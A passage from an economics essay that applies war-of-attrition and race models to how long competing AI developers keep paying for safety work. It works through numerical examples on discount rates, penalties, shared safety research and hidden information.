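Short timelines, meaning an expectation that AI will soon transform the economy, can lengthen or shorten the holding time. Suppose the developers think there is a 20% chance of such a transformation each year, and so expect it in five years on average. If it would make today's market positions worthless, the 20% is added to the discount rate, just as a disaster rate would be. With a discount rate of 10%, the combined rate is 30%, and the mean holding time in the second case falls to 3.3 years.

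But the survivor might profit only when the transformation comes. Suppose a developer that had outlasted its rival would receive $20 billion on that day, and that neither developer would receive anything if the transformation came while both were still holding out. Before the transformation, the prize is worth $13.3 billion to the survivor, and the mean holding time is 6.7 years. If the developers expected the transformation in 20 years on average, the prize would be worth only $6.7 billion and the mean holding time would be 3.3 years. Whether a company will be patient therefore depends both on when its executive expects powerful AI to arrive and on what the executive expects to happen to the company's profits afterwards.

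Investors' short horizons shorten the contest only when the share price fails to reflect later income. An investor who plans to sell in three years still cares about income in year ten if the buyer will pay for it. Suppose that in the second case, at a rate of 10%, investors valued only the survivor's first five years of extra income. *V* would fall from $20 billion to $7.9 billion, and the mean holding time from ten years to 3.9. In the fourth case the survivor earns nothing extra for five years, so such investors would put no value on the prize and the developers would drop out of the contest at once. Such mispricing may be a problem for safety work, because outsiders have trouble judging how good the work is until something goes wrong.

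Founders who care about the distant future might choose a discount rate close to zero. At 1%, the second case gives a mean holding time of 100 years, which is not credible because no advantage over a competitor is likely to last that long. Disaster risk also limits how much a lower discount rate lengthens the holding time. If the disaster rate is 10%, lowering the discount rate from 10% to 1% raises the mean from five years to only about nine.

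Such founders probably also want to prevent a disaster for its own sake. That concern is better treated as a benefit of the safety work than as a low discount rate, because a person can be very patient about money and indifferent to other people's safety. The founders' patience may have little effect if the company depends on less patient funders. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are about six times its cash on hand, so it will need either large future revenues or outside finance.

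A combined rate, *r* + *λ*, between 10% and 30% a year seems reasonable for a frontier developer, though this range is a judgement rather than a measurement. In the second case, the mean holding time is ten years at the bottom of that range and 3.3 years at the top. The choice of rate could therefore change the mean holding time by a factor of three, even if an analyst knew the running cost and the survivor's yearly income exactly.

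### Developers that favour the present

A company may not have a single discount rate. Suppose half the weight in its decisions goes to people who discount at 5% a year and half to people who discount at 20%. The company then discounts the coming year at about 12%, but discounts a payment 20 years away at an average of about 8% a year. It may plan to keep paying for safety work next year and then, when next year comes, find the cost too high, even though it has learned nothing new. Economists call a strong preference for immediate payoffs "present bias".

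*Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemma With Procrastinators* (Shi, 2025) studies how present bias affects two players who each hope the other will volunteer for a task. The volunteer bears a cost immediately, and both players benefit later. Each player discounts all future payoffs by an extra factor and knows that it will be tempted to procrastinate again. If the cost is small or the players are similarly biased, there is an equilibrium in which both randomise, and the average delay grows as either becomes more biased. In a numerical example, two equally biased players take about 2.7 periods to get a volunteer.

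When one player is sufficiently more biased than the other, the delay in the example vanishes. The more biased player is so slow to act that the other prefers to do the job itself and volunteers at once. Shi finds only one equilibrium in this case in which the players' behaviour stays the same from period to period, and the more biased player never volunteers in it. If the players discount at constant rates, either might still be the one to volunteer, or both might randomise, even when they differ just as widely in patience.

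A developer that drops its safety work saves money now but loses later, when it misses out on the prize. Present bias should therefore shorten the contest. A biased developer counts today's running cost in full but discounts most of the prize, so it needs a higher chance that its rival will drop its own safety work to make waiting worthwhile.

*A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game* (Huang and Zhou, 2021) analyzes a negotiation between two firms that need each other's technology for a joint project. Each firm wants the other to accept the smaller share of the revenue and pay the start-up cost, which varies at random but tends to rise. The firms' yearly discount rates are lower for payoffs further in the future. Huang and Zhou suppose that one firm begins by refusing ever to give in, then work out how each firm would respond to the other, given that it may later change its mind.

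If the firm that refuses is at least as patient as its rival, the refusal works, and the rival gives in once the start-up cost is low enough. If the refusing firm is very impatient and its rival very patient, the refusal fails and the refusing firm eventually gives in. A firm that is only slightly less patient than its rival can still win, so the more patient firm does not always prevail. When the firms are equally patient, a refusal by either one works, so the outcome also depends on the starting point.

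A developer that publicly promises never to drop its safety work is in a similar position to the firm that refuses first. Its rivals may doubt the promise if they know its investors want their money back soon.

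## How the payoffs decide whether there is a contest at all

The formula for the exit rate applies only if the survivor's value *V* exceeds the dropper's value *W*. If a developer would rather be the first to drop its safety work than the last one doing it, it gains nothing by waiting.

Suppose two developers each earn $4 billion a year, after paying for safety work, for as long as both continue that work.

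- If a developer that dropped alone would earn $3.6 billion, neither would drop.
- If it would earn $4.2 billion and leave its rival with $4.8 billion, both would like to stop paying, but each would prefer the other to stop first. This is a war of attrition.
- If it would earn $4.8 billion and leave its rival with $4.2 billion, each would hurry to drop first.

### What a rival's drop is worth

The argument that *V* exceeds *W* rests on trust. A bank or hospital that has to answer for its suppliers' failures may refuse to buy from a developer that has cut its testing. Two developers that both test split these customers, but once one stops, the other can have them all and may be able to charge them more. Researchers who joined a company because of its safety work may leave when it drops that work, and the developer still doing it is an obvious place to go. A regulator may also accept that developer's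 test results more readily, or ask it to help write rules that its rival will have to meet.

These gains arise because a reputation for care is worth more when the competitor has lost its own. They also depend on outsiders noticing that the competitor has cut its testing, which it has every reason to do quietly. There is little evidence that AI companies would gain in this way. Hornstein reports that startup customers worried about pledges to slow down, which suggests that some buyers care more about getting the next model on time.

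The premise may be wrong because a developer that drops safety work stays in the market. It saves the cost of that work and can use the same engineers and computers to build more capable systems. Those systems may attract more customers than its lost reputation drives away. If the careful developer falls far enough behind, its reputation may not save it, because few customers will choose a safer product that is much less capable.

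Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, formalizes this argument. Each player in his model chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, and a player with stronger technology is more likely to win. The risk of a catastrophe, which would hit everyone, depends only on the least restrained player. A player more careful than a rival therefore gives up strength without making anyone safer. Suppose the odds of winning rise with the square of a player's strength. A careful developer half as strong as its rival would then win 20% of the time. If it loosened its restraints to match its rival's, it would win half the time, and the risk of catastrophe would stay the same.

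Two of Polborn's assumptions matter a great deal here. The first is that nobody rewards restraint for its own sake, as a cautious customer would. The second is that a careful player cannot lower the total risk while a reckless one remains. If each company's systems could instead cause a separate disaster, a lone careful developer would still reduce the danger and would have some reason to continue.

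When *V* is below *W*, and either developer would drop safety work once its rival did, safety work ends on the first day. If A expects B to drop it next month, A does better to drop it this month. B, expecting that, does better to drop it next week, and the same reasoning continues back to the first day. Patience lengthens many wars of attrition, but it doesn't help here because a patient developer also wants to drop safety work first.

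After one developer drops its safety work, the other might instead continue, if it would earn more as the only careful company than as one of two careless ones. That depends on a fourth income, which each developer earns after both have dropped the work.

### A race with a chance of discovery

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a race game that contains all four incomes. Two developers compete over a series of rounds, and each chooses to be safe or unsafe in every round. Being safe costs *c*, which here means the full cost of safety work before any revenue it attracts. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works *s* times as fast. But with probability *p*, outsiders discover that it has ignored safety, and it earns nothing in that round.

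Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, explain how the payoffs arise. The market is worth *b* per round, and the developers divide it in proportion to their speed. A developer's income in each pairing is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *p*)*b*/(*s* + 1) + *pb* − *c* |
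| Developer is unsafe | (1 − *p*)*sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *p*²)*b*/2 |

A safe developer facing an unsafe one usually gets the smaller share of the market, but it gets the whole market if outsiders discover its rival's unsafe practices. Two unsafe developers split the market if both escape discovery, and if only one escapes, it gets the whole market.

Cimpeanu and colleagues print 1 − *p* in the last cell of their matrix, but their derivation gives 1 − *p*², which is correct. In the example below, using the misprinted value would make the range of *p* in which a war of attrition can occur about a third wider.

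Suppose a round lasts a year, *b* is $10 billion, *c* is $1 billion and *s* is 1.5. A developer's yearly income, in billions of dollars, then depends on the chance of discovery as follows:

| Chance of discovery | Both safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.55 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

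At 20%, a developer earns more by dropping safety work, whatever its rival does. Its income rises from $4 billion to $4.8 billion if the rival keeps up safety work, and from $4.2 billion to $4.8 billion if the rival does not. Both developers therefore drop it at once. At 40%, keeping up safety work earns more in either case, so neither developer drops it.

When *p* is 0.30, a developer earns more by dropping its safety work if its rival is safe, but more by staying safe if its rival is unsafe. Each wants to be the one that stays safe while the other drops. This happens only when *p* is between about 0.27 and 0.33. Above one-third, a developer that drops alone earns less than the $4 billion it had before. Below 0.27, a developer whose rival has dropped earns more by dropping too. Between 0.25 and 0.27, this is true even though a lone safe developer earns more than its unsafe rival, so *V*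 can look larger than *W* when the survivor would not keep up its safety work.

To get a holding time from the game, suppose that the payoffs repeat every year and that a developer cannot restore its safety work after dropping it, perhaps because its safety staff have left. With *p* at 0.3, waiting costs a developer the extra $200 million a year it could earn by dropping. If its rival drops first, it will earn $600 million a year more than the rival, which is worth $600 million divided by the discount rate, *r*. Each developer's exit rate is the cost of waiting divided by this prize, or *r*/3. The mean holding time for two such developers is therefore 1.5/*r*, which is 15 years at a discount rate of 10% and 7.5 years at 20%. As before, this assumes no chance that either drops at the start.

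Small errors in *p*, the chance of discovery, make the estimated mean holding time unreliable. At a discount rate of 10%, it is 5.6 years if *p* is 28% and 52.5 years if *p* is 32%. Nobody knows to within four percentage points how likely outsiders are to detect a secret cut in testing.

The range of *p* is narrow because the two developers compete for a fixed amount of customers' money. When one drops, their combined income rises by exactly the $1 billion that the dropper saves. For the survivor to gain more than the dropper, the customers who switch must bring it more than half of that amount. But the dropper has to keep some of the saving, or it would not drop. A war of attrition therefore requires dropping to be profitable, but by less than $500 million a year in a market worth $10 billion.

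Whether a contest can occur also depends on whether the market can grow or shrink. If the dropper's faster progress brought in new customers without taking any from the survivor, dropping could be more profitable and *V* could still exceed *W*. If news of the drop made customers distrust all AI companies, the survivor would lose part of its reward, leaving less room for a contest. The game also assumes that discovery does damage for only one year. If customers stayed away for several years, the effect would be the same as raising *p*, so even a small chance of discovery might keep both developers doing safety work.

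### How a penalty changes the holding time

Suppose a government charges the dropper $100 million a year for as long as it goes without safety work. With *p* at 0.3, the dropper's income falls from $4.2 billion to $4.1 billion. Waiting then costs $100 million a year instead of $200 million, and the gap between survivor and dropper grows from $600 million to $700 million. At a discount rate of 10%, the mean holding time rises from 15 years to 35. A single fine of $1 billion on the day of the drop would have the same effect, because $100 million a year forever has a present value of $1 billion at that rate.

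| Yearly penalty on the dropper | Mean holding time at *r* = 10% |
|---|---|
| None | 15 years |
| $50 million | 22 years |
| $100 million | 35 years |
| $150 million | 75 years |
| $200 million or more | Neither drops |

Each additional $50 million in penalties adds more time than the one before, because the remaining gain from dropping safety work shrinks. A $200 million penalty removes that gain. These figures are the average penalty a developer expects to pay for dropping the work, so a regulator that caught only half of the developers who did so would have to charge twice as much.

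A small penalty is not enough to create a contest. When the chance of discovery is 20%, a developer gains at least $600 million a year by dropping safety work, whatever its rival does, so with a penalty of $100 million both developers drop it on the first day. A war of attrition begins only once the penalty passes $600 million. At $700 million, the mean holding time is five years at a discount rate of 10%. Above $800 million, neither developer drops safety work. If a regulator raised its fines gradually, safety work would stay unchanged for a long time and then increase sharply.

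These calculations assume that the penalty is certain to remain in force. If a developer expected the government to abolish the penalty within a few years, it would count only the payments due before then, and the holding time would be shorter. The effect of an actual law or fine therefore depends on how long developers expect it to last as well as on its size.

### When the fastest developer takes a final prize

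So far the developers have earned money only from yearly sales. Han and colleagues add a large final prize for the first developer to reach supremacy in some field of AI. A safe developer needs a fixed number of rounds to get there, and an unsafe one finishes *s* times sooner. If two developers finish together, they share the prize.

An unsafe developer also runs a risk of a personal disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. To see which behaviour spreads, the researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In long races, where yearly sales matter more than the final prize, safe developers do well over a wide range of conditions. In short races, where the final prize matters most, the result depends on the disaster risk. With *s* at 1.5:

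- Below 33%, unsafe development earns the developers more as a group, and it spreads.
- Between 33% and 78%, all of them would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads.

The researchers call the middle range the dilemma zone. They measure welfare as the average benefit to the competing developers, so counting harm to the public would make safety desirable at lower levels of risk too.

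The short race is not a war of attrition. A safe developer never wins the final prize against an unsafe one, even if the unsafe one has a disaster, so it has almost nothing to gain if its rival drops safety work. Both developers can still stay safe if the risk of disaster is above 67%, because safety is then the best response to a safe rival. But each wants the other to stay safe, and if one dropped safety work, the other would do best to drop it too.

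A small final prize is enough to end the contest in the earlier example. With *p* at 0.3 and no disaster risk, a lone safe developer earns $4.8 billion a year, $250 million more than if it joined its rival in being unsafe. But by joining, it would also get half of the final prize, and sooner. In a race that takes safe developers ten years, joining is more profitable if the prize is more than about $3.3 billion, a third of one year's sales in this market. A developer that expects the fastest company to win something much larger, as Mowshowitz believes Anthropic does, has little reason to hope that its rival will drop its safety work first.

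The final prize might instead go to the developer that governments or the public trust most. A state choosing one company to run its most sensitive systems could well prefer the careful one, and such a prize would raise *V*. Han's game does not allow for this, because only speed determines who wins.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 online participants, who played companies developing a technology. The payoffs in each round were those of the game above with *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no chance of discovery, so unsafe play always earned more within a round. Each race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player with more progress at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency. A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything.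 The chance rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers had predicted less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A rival's last move predicted participants' choices better than the maximum risk did. When two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would play unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the patterns do not prove that one player's move caused the other's. They are consistent with the view that careful players follow a reckless rival when the prize depends on speed. Because the experimenters chose the payoffs, the results cannot show whether real developers face this kind of race.

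Developers might also penalise each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added safe developers that slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. The penalty also slows the punisher, and in the extreme case both developers stop. The punisher then earns less than its unsafe opponent because it is still paying for safety work, but punishers do well when they meet each other. If the final prize is large enough, this is enough for safety to prevail throughout the dilemma zone. At lower levels of risk, the same penalties can hold back development that would have made the developers better off. Rewarding safe rivals by speeding them up avoids this problem.

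### Races in which developers choose a safety level once

In another group of models, each developer chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and the developers then race once. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early example. Bova, Müller and Harack's *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds a transformative AI system first. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team dislikes another team winning. A team with *e* = 0 does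 not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead in capability over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader sets its safety level at 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own level below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2. Losing is worth half of 0.4, which is 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3, and would, because losing would be worth only 0.25. The leader therefore stays at 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

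More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and *e* is 1, the average chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five.

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause, a promise by every team to give away part of the prize if it wins. Suppose the winner in the example gives half of its prize to good causes, and each team values these donations at 80% of the same amount of its own profit. Losing is then less painful, and the effective value of *e* falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, so the leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72 without tempting the second team to overtake.

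Sharing the prize has the opposite effect in a war of attrition, where halving the prize halves the mean holding time if the cost of waiting stays the same. Before proposing that AI companies share their profits, a government would need to know whether those profits go to the fastest company or to the one that holds out longest.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI destroys everyone's prospects. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

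Above a critical market size, firms in this model keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. Below the critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety.

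A firm in the model can gain by convincingly committing itself to a slower and safer approach, because its rivals then slow down too. In a war of attrition, by contrast, a careful developer gains when its rival gives up being careful. The model also gives AI companies a commercial reason to ask for regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita points out. A rule that slows everyone means that no firm has to sacrifice safety to keep up.

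The models differ on how market structure affects safety. In Polborn's earlier model, two players can be more reckless than three or more, at least when they value winning much less than survival. If the chance of winning is proportional to the strength of a player's technology, making it 1% stronger raises that chance by about 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, but only 0.16 points against four. Players therefore have less reason to loosen restraints when they have more rivals. Polborn co-wrote both papers, so the difference comes from the assumptions. Restraint doesn't directly use up resources in the earlier model, whereas firms in the later one must divert resources from speed to safety.

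Safety may be more dependable when one developer has a large advantage. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race in which a large enough subsidy to a single developer lets it win and still be as safe as the government wants. The winner's lead has a similar effect in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Cheaper computing power for everyone can make AI less safe if the effort needed to make a system safe grows quickly enough with its performance.

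None of these models can predict how long safety work will last. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.4 cannot change it later, incurs no cost that builds up while it waits, and never sees its rival drop safety work first. Speed determines who finishes first, or how soon AGI arrives, but the developers make no decisions along the way. To predict how long developers will keep up safety work, a model needs a cost that continues over time, repeated chances for each developer to stop bearing it, and some way for one developer's stopping to affect the other.

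An analyst could re-solve a model of a one-time race each year with new figures. If the leader's advantage in the example shrank from 0.5 to 0.2 over five years, its best safety level would fall from 1 to 0.4. But the five-year timing would come entirely from the analyst's assumption about how fast the lead shrinks.

Models of one-time races allow for partial safety, which the simple war of attrition leaves out. A real developer is more likely to shorten its tests or release a model a month early than to end all its safety work in one day. Several small cuts could have the same result without any single date on which the developer gave up safety work.

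### Safety research that rivals can share

Some safety work benefits a developer's rivals as much as the developer itself. Any company can use a published method for detecting dangerous behaviour, for example, whereas a filter built into one company's model protects only that model. Economists call the published method a public good because everyone can use it, no matter who pays for it. Each developer therefore waits for a rival to pay, as in Bliss and Nalebuff's model of volunteering.

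Here the war of attrition ends when a developer decides to start spending on the method, rather than when one drops its safeguards. *W* is what the method is worth to a developer that builds it, after paying the cost, and *V* is what it is worth to a developer that gets it free. *V* is always larger than *W* by the cost of building the method, so the premise that was doubtful for safeguards holds automatically.

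In the earlier example, a testing method was worth $300 million to each of two developers. At a discount rate of 10%, the average wait for it rises from 2.5 years if the method costs $100 million to five years at $150 million, ten years at $200 million and 25 years at $250 million. At any of these costs, the method would be worth building even for a developer working alone. Rivals are likely to delay longest on the most expensive research, which may include the most important.

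Waiting reduces the developers' combined gain, as fighting over a prize does. If one developer built the $100 million method immediately, the two would gain a total of $500 million. In the drawn-out equilibrium, each expects to gain only $200 million, the same as if it had built the method immediately. Their expected total is therefore $400 million, so the delay costs them an average of $100 million, as much as the method.

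The policies that help are also different. A government that refunded half of the $100 million would cut the average wait from 2.5 years to one, because it would reward the developer that gives in first. In a contest over existing safeguards, the same kind of reward would shorten the time both developers stay safe. Two developers could also agree to split the cost, since each would get the method at once for $50 million and neither would gain by waiting.

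Experience can also be a shared good, because a company can learn what goes wrong with a rival's model without releasing its own, though some company has to release a model first. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, and too few then enter. If being first brings a large enough advantage, they instead release their products too early, which is more likely when their technologies are similar.

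Shared research can also lose funding after it has begun. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million a year on the same research, one team would be enough, and the results are worth $150 million a year to each. The first to stop saves $100 million a year and still gets the results. The other then gains $50 million a year by continuing, so it has no reason to stop. Here *W* exceeds *V* and each developer wants to stop first, but one team can continue indefinitely. If both stopped at the same time, each would start waiting for the other to resume.

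## When rivals hide their staying power or may never give up

The models so far assume that each developer knows what safety work costs its rival and what the rival would gain by outlasting it, but real companies have to guess. A developer may know roughly how many people a competitor employs on testing, but not how many of its customers would leave if the testing stopped. When these figures are hidden, a rival's long record of safety work gives evidence about them, which it did not in the basic contest.

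### When each developer knows only its own prize

Suppose two developers each pay $1 billion a year for safety work, the one that drops out gets nothing, and neither discounts the future. Each developer's prize is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $20 billion, and only that developer knows it. The average prize is $10 billion, the same as in the basic contest.

A developer with a larger prize holds out longer. Another month costs every developer the same, but the chance that the rival gives up during that month is worth more to a developer with more to win. Each developer can therefore choose in advance a definite date to give up. As in Harsanyi's argument, that date looks random to the rival, which doesn't know the size of the developer's prize.

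Levin derives the date by asking when a little more waiting would just break even. Let *T*(*v*) be how long a developer with prize *v* is willing to hold out when holding out costs 1 per unit of time. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of developers with a prize below *v*, and let *f*(*v*)*dv* be the share with a prize between *v* and *v* + *dv*. To outlast rivals in that narrow range, a developer has to stay for an extra time *T*′(*v*)*dv*, which is also what the extra time costs. A rival that is still there must have a prize of at least *v*, so the chance that it is in the range is *f*(*v*)*dv*/(1 − *F*(*v*)). Winning is worth *v*, so the cost equals the average gain when

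*T*′(*v*) = *v f*(*v*)/(1 − *F*(*v*)).

A developer whose prize is zero drops out at once, so *T*(0) = 0. If prizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *F*(*v*) = *v* and *f*(*v*) = 1. The equation becomes *T*′(*v*) = *v*/(1 − *v*), so *T*(*v*) = −*v* − ln(1 − *v*). In the example, one unit of prize is $20 billion and one unit of time is 20 years, the time it takes to spend that much.

| Prize | *v* | *T*(*v*) | Planned holding time |
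|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.19 | 3.9 years |
| $18 billion | 0.9 | 1.40 | 28 years |
| $19.8 billion | 0.99 | 3.62 | 72 years |

A developer with a prize of $12 billion plans to hold out for 6.3 years. By then it knows that its rival's prize is between $12 billion and $20 billion. Holding out for about 55 more days would cost $150 million and outlast a rival with a prize of up to $12.1 billion. The chance that the rival's prize is that small is one in 80, so the expected gain from staying is one-eightieth of $12 billion, which is also $150 million.

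The developer with the $18 billion prize is willing to spend $28 billion because, as in the basic contest, it weighs only the cost of each additional day against the chance of winning. At the start, its expected net gain is about $8 billion.

The mean holding time is 3.3 years, compared with five years when both developers are known to have a prize of $10 billion, so the public gets less safety work. Half of the contests end within about 13 months, because a developer with a small prize gives up early. The developers are better off than in the basic contest, where fighting used up the whole prize. Here the developer with the larger prize always wins. That prize averages $13.3 billion, and the two developers together spend an average of $6.7 billion.

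### What each developer learns from waiting

At the start, developer A thinks developer B's prize could be anything up to $20 billion. If B is still doing safety work after 3.9 years, A can rule out any prize below $10 billion, and its average estimate of B's prize rises from $10 billion to $15 billion. B learns the same about A. If A's prize is $12 billion, its chance of winning falls from 60% at the start to 20% after 3.9 years, and A gives up after 6.3 years if B hasn't already.

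To an outsider who sees only that both developers are still in the contest, the same news is encouraging, because the longer the contest has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. Each developer's exit rate is still the running cost divided by a prize, but the prize is now that of a developer about to drop out, and it rises as developers with smaller prizes leave. The exit rate is therefore 0.1 a year after 3.9 years and 0.056 after 28. The expected time remaining is 3.3 years at the start, 6.7 years after 3.9 years and 9.3 years after 28, whereas in the basic contest it was always five years.

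These figures assume that the two developers' prizes are unrelated. But two AI companies that read the same market research will probably have similar estimates of what customers would pay for a careful supplier. Krishna and Morgan (1994), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, study contestants whose private estimates tend to be high or low together. Under their conditions, contestants spend more on average than bidders would in any other known sealed-bid auction. If that applies to AI developers, the extra spending would go to safety work.

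A planned exit date also makes less sense if the market keeps changing. In Kwon and Palczewski's *Exit game with private information* (2024), each player watches market conditions and keeps revising its belief about its rival. A player leaves as soon as that belief crosses a threshold set by its own private information, so good or bad news can change when it leaves.

### Developers that never need to drop

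There can still be many equilibria when each developer's prize is hidden from its rival. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) gives a family of equilibria for uniformly distributed prizes, in which one player is more aggressive than the other only because both expect it to be. In one of them, developer A would hold out for 5.8 years with a prize of $10 billion, while B would hold out for only 2.4 years with the same prize. With that prize, A would outlast B if B's prize were below $13.3 billion.

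Fudenberg and Tirole obtained a single equilibrium in their theory of exit in duopoly by adding the assumption that some firms may have costs so low that they should never leave, whatever the other firm does. A firm that has to guess its rival's costs grows more pessimistic as the rival stays, because a rival that stays probably has low costs.

This assumption makes it expensive to threaten never to drop. Without it, there is an equilibrium in which A drops at once because B plans never to drop, and B's plan costs nothing because A is sure to go. But if A might be a firm that never needs to leave, B could lose money forever, so if staying costs B anything, it will plan to drop eventually. That gives A some reason to wait. The same argument limits A's threats, and only one equilibrium remains.

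*Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2013) extends the theory to several competitors and applies it to American cinemas losing their audience to television. Each owner compares the rising cost of staying open with the chance that a competitor will close first, and the cinema with the highest fixed costs closes first. If the owners knew each other's costs, each would close as soon as their cinema began losing money. When costs are hidden, an owner may run at a loss for a while in the hope that a competitor is doing worse.

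An AI developer is like a firm that never needs to leave only if the profit from its safety work is at least as large as the interest on what dropping the work would bring in. If the work costs $500 million a year and brings in $600 million, the running cost *c* is minus $100 million. But if dropping the work would let the developer release a product worth $2 billion, waiting costs it $200 million a year in interest at a discount rate of 10%. Its total cost of waiting is then $100 million a year, and it may eventually drop the work even though the work pays for itself.

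The effect of such developers can be worked out by applying the same break-even rule to costs. Suppose both developers are known to have a prize of $10 billion, and dropping brings in nothing. Each one's running cost is equally likely to be anything between minus $250 million and $1 billion a year, so one developer in five has safety work that pays for itself. Ignoring discounting, the planned holding times are:

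| Running cost per year | Planned holding time | Chance by then that a remaining rival's safety work pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Drops at once | 20% |
| $500 million | 7.3 years | 33% |
| $250 million | 19 years | 50% |
| Below zero | Never drops | |

In 4% of these contests neither developer ever drops its safety work, and in another 32% exactly one of them would never drop it. A government that helped more developers profit from safety work, for instance by buying only from those that test thoroughly, would therefore both lengthen the wait before a developer gives up and increase the number of contests in which at least one never does.

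Gieczewski points out that in a price war that depends on hidden information, a credible look at a rival's accounts could radically change the outcome or end the fight immediately. If B proved that its safety work made a profit, and A was losing money on its own safety work, A would have no reason to wait for B to quit and would drop the work that day. A law requiring companies to publish what they spend on safety and earn from it could have this side effect. Seeing the accounts would make no difference in the kind of contest Gieczewski models, where both companies hold out because they hope the market will turn in their favour.

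### Rivals that may be committed

A developer may also keep up its safety work when that work loses money, because its founders believe in it or its owners have no power to end it. Game theorists use the term "committed type" for a player that never gives in, and every other player is an ordinary player.

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero object that models with committed types abandon the study of rational actors. That objection is weaker here because, as Myatt notes, a player need not be insane to fight forever. A rival can't tell a profitable safety programme from a sincere one. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero also prove that a small chance of committed types affects the equilibrium in the same way as making the winner's cost rise slightly with its own planned exit date. Myatt interprets that added cost as a chance that a player fails to notice its rival's exit and carries on until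 its own planned date. This may well happen among developers, who can cut their testing quietly. The risk of missing a rival's exit makes a plan to hold out forever costly even for the winner. With prizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, either change rules out every equilibrium except the one that treats the two players alike.

Committed types became popular in economics through a puzzle about chain stores. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, each deciding in turn whether to enter its market. Fighting an entrant costs the monopolist more than giving way, so it will give way to the last one, when there are no later entrants to deter. The next-to-last competitor knows this and also enters, and the same reasoning applies to every competitor before it.

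A slight doubt about the monopolist changes this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it enjoys fighting, and that an entrant gains as much from a monopolist that gives way as it loses from one that fights. The first 17 of 20 possible entrants then stay away, because they know how an ordinary monopolist would respond. To keep up the belief that it might enjoy fighting, it would certainly fight any of the first 16, and would fight the 17th with a probability of about 78%. Kreps and Wilson also describe a version in which each side has doubts about the other. Both may then fight, even though it is almost certain at the outset that both will lose money in the short run.

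*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes this two-sided doubt for two people dividing a sum of money. Some negotiators are committed to a fixed share and will never accept less. Ordinary negotiators choose a committed type to imitate, then each waits for the other to accept its demand. If both demand 60%, the one who gives in gets 40% (*W*) and the other gets 60% (*V*). Waiting only delays the payoff, so the exit rate follows the earlier formula, *rW*/(*V* − *W*). At a discount rate of 10%, it is 0.2 a year.

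The same reasoning applies to two identical developers in the basic contest. Let *z* be the chance, at the start, that a developer is committed. For an ordinary A to be indifferent between waiting and dropping, B must drop at the usual rate *h* = *c*/*V*, counting both the chance that B is ordinary and the chance that it is committed. The chance that B has not dropped after *t* years is therefore *e* to the power −*ht*, as before. But a committed B never drops, so this chance cannot fall below *z*. When it reaches *z*, every ordinary developer has given in. That happens at time

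*T* = ln(1/*z*)/*h*.

With *z* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.1 a year, *T* is 23 years. If safety work cost four times as much for the same prize, *h* would be 0.4 and *T* would be 5.8 years. The chance that a developer still doing safety work is committed grows as follows:

| Chance that a remaining developer is committed | Time taken when *h* = 0.1 | Time taken when *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At the start | At the start |
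| 20% | 6.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 16 years | 4.0 years |
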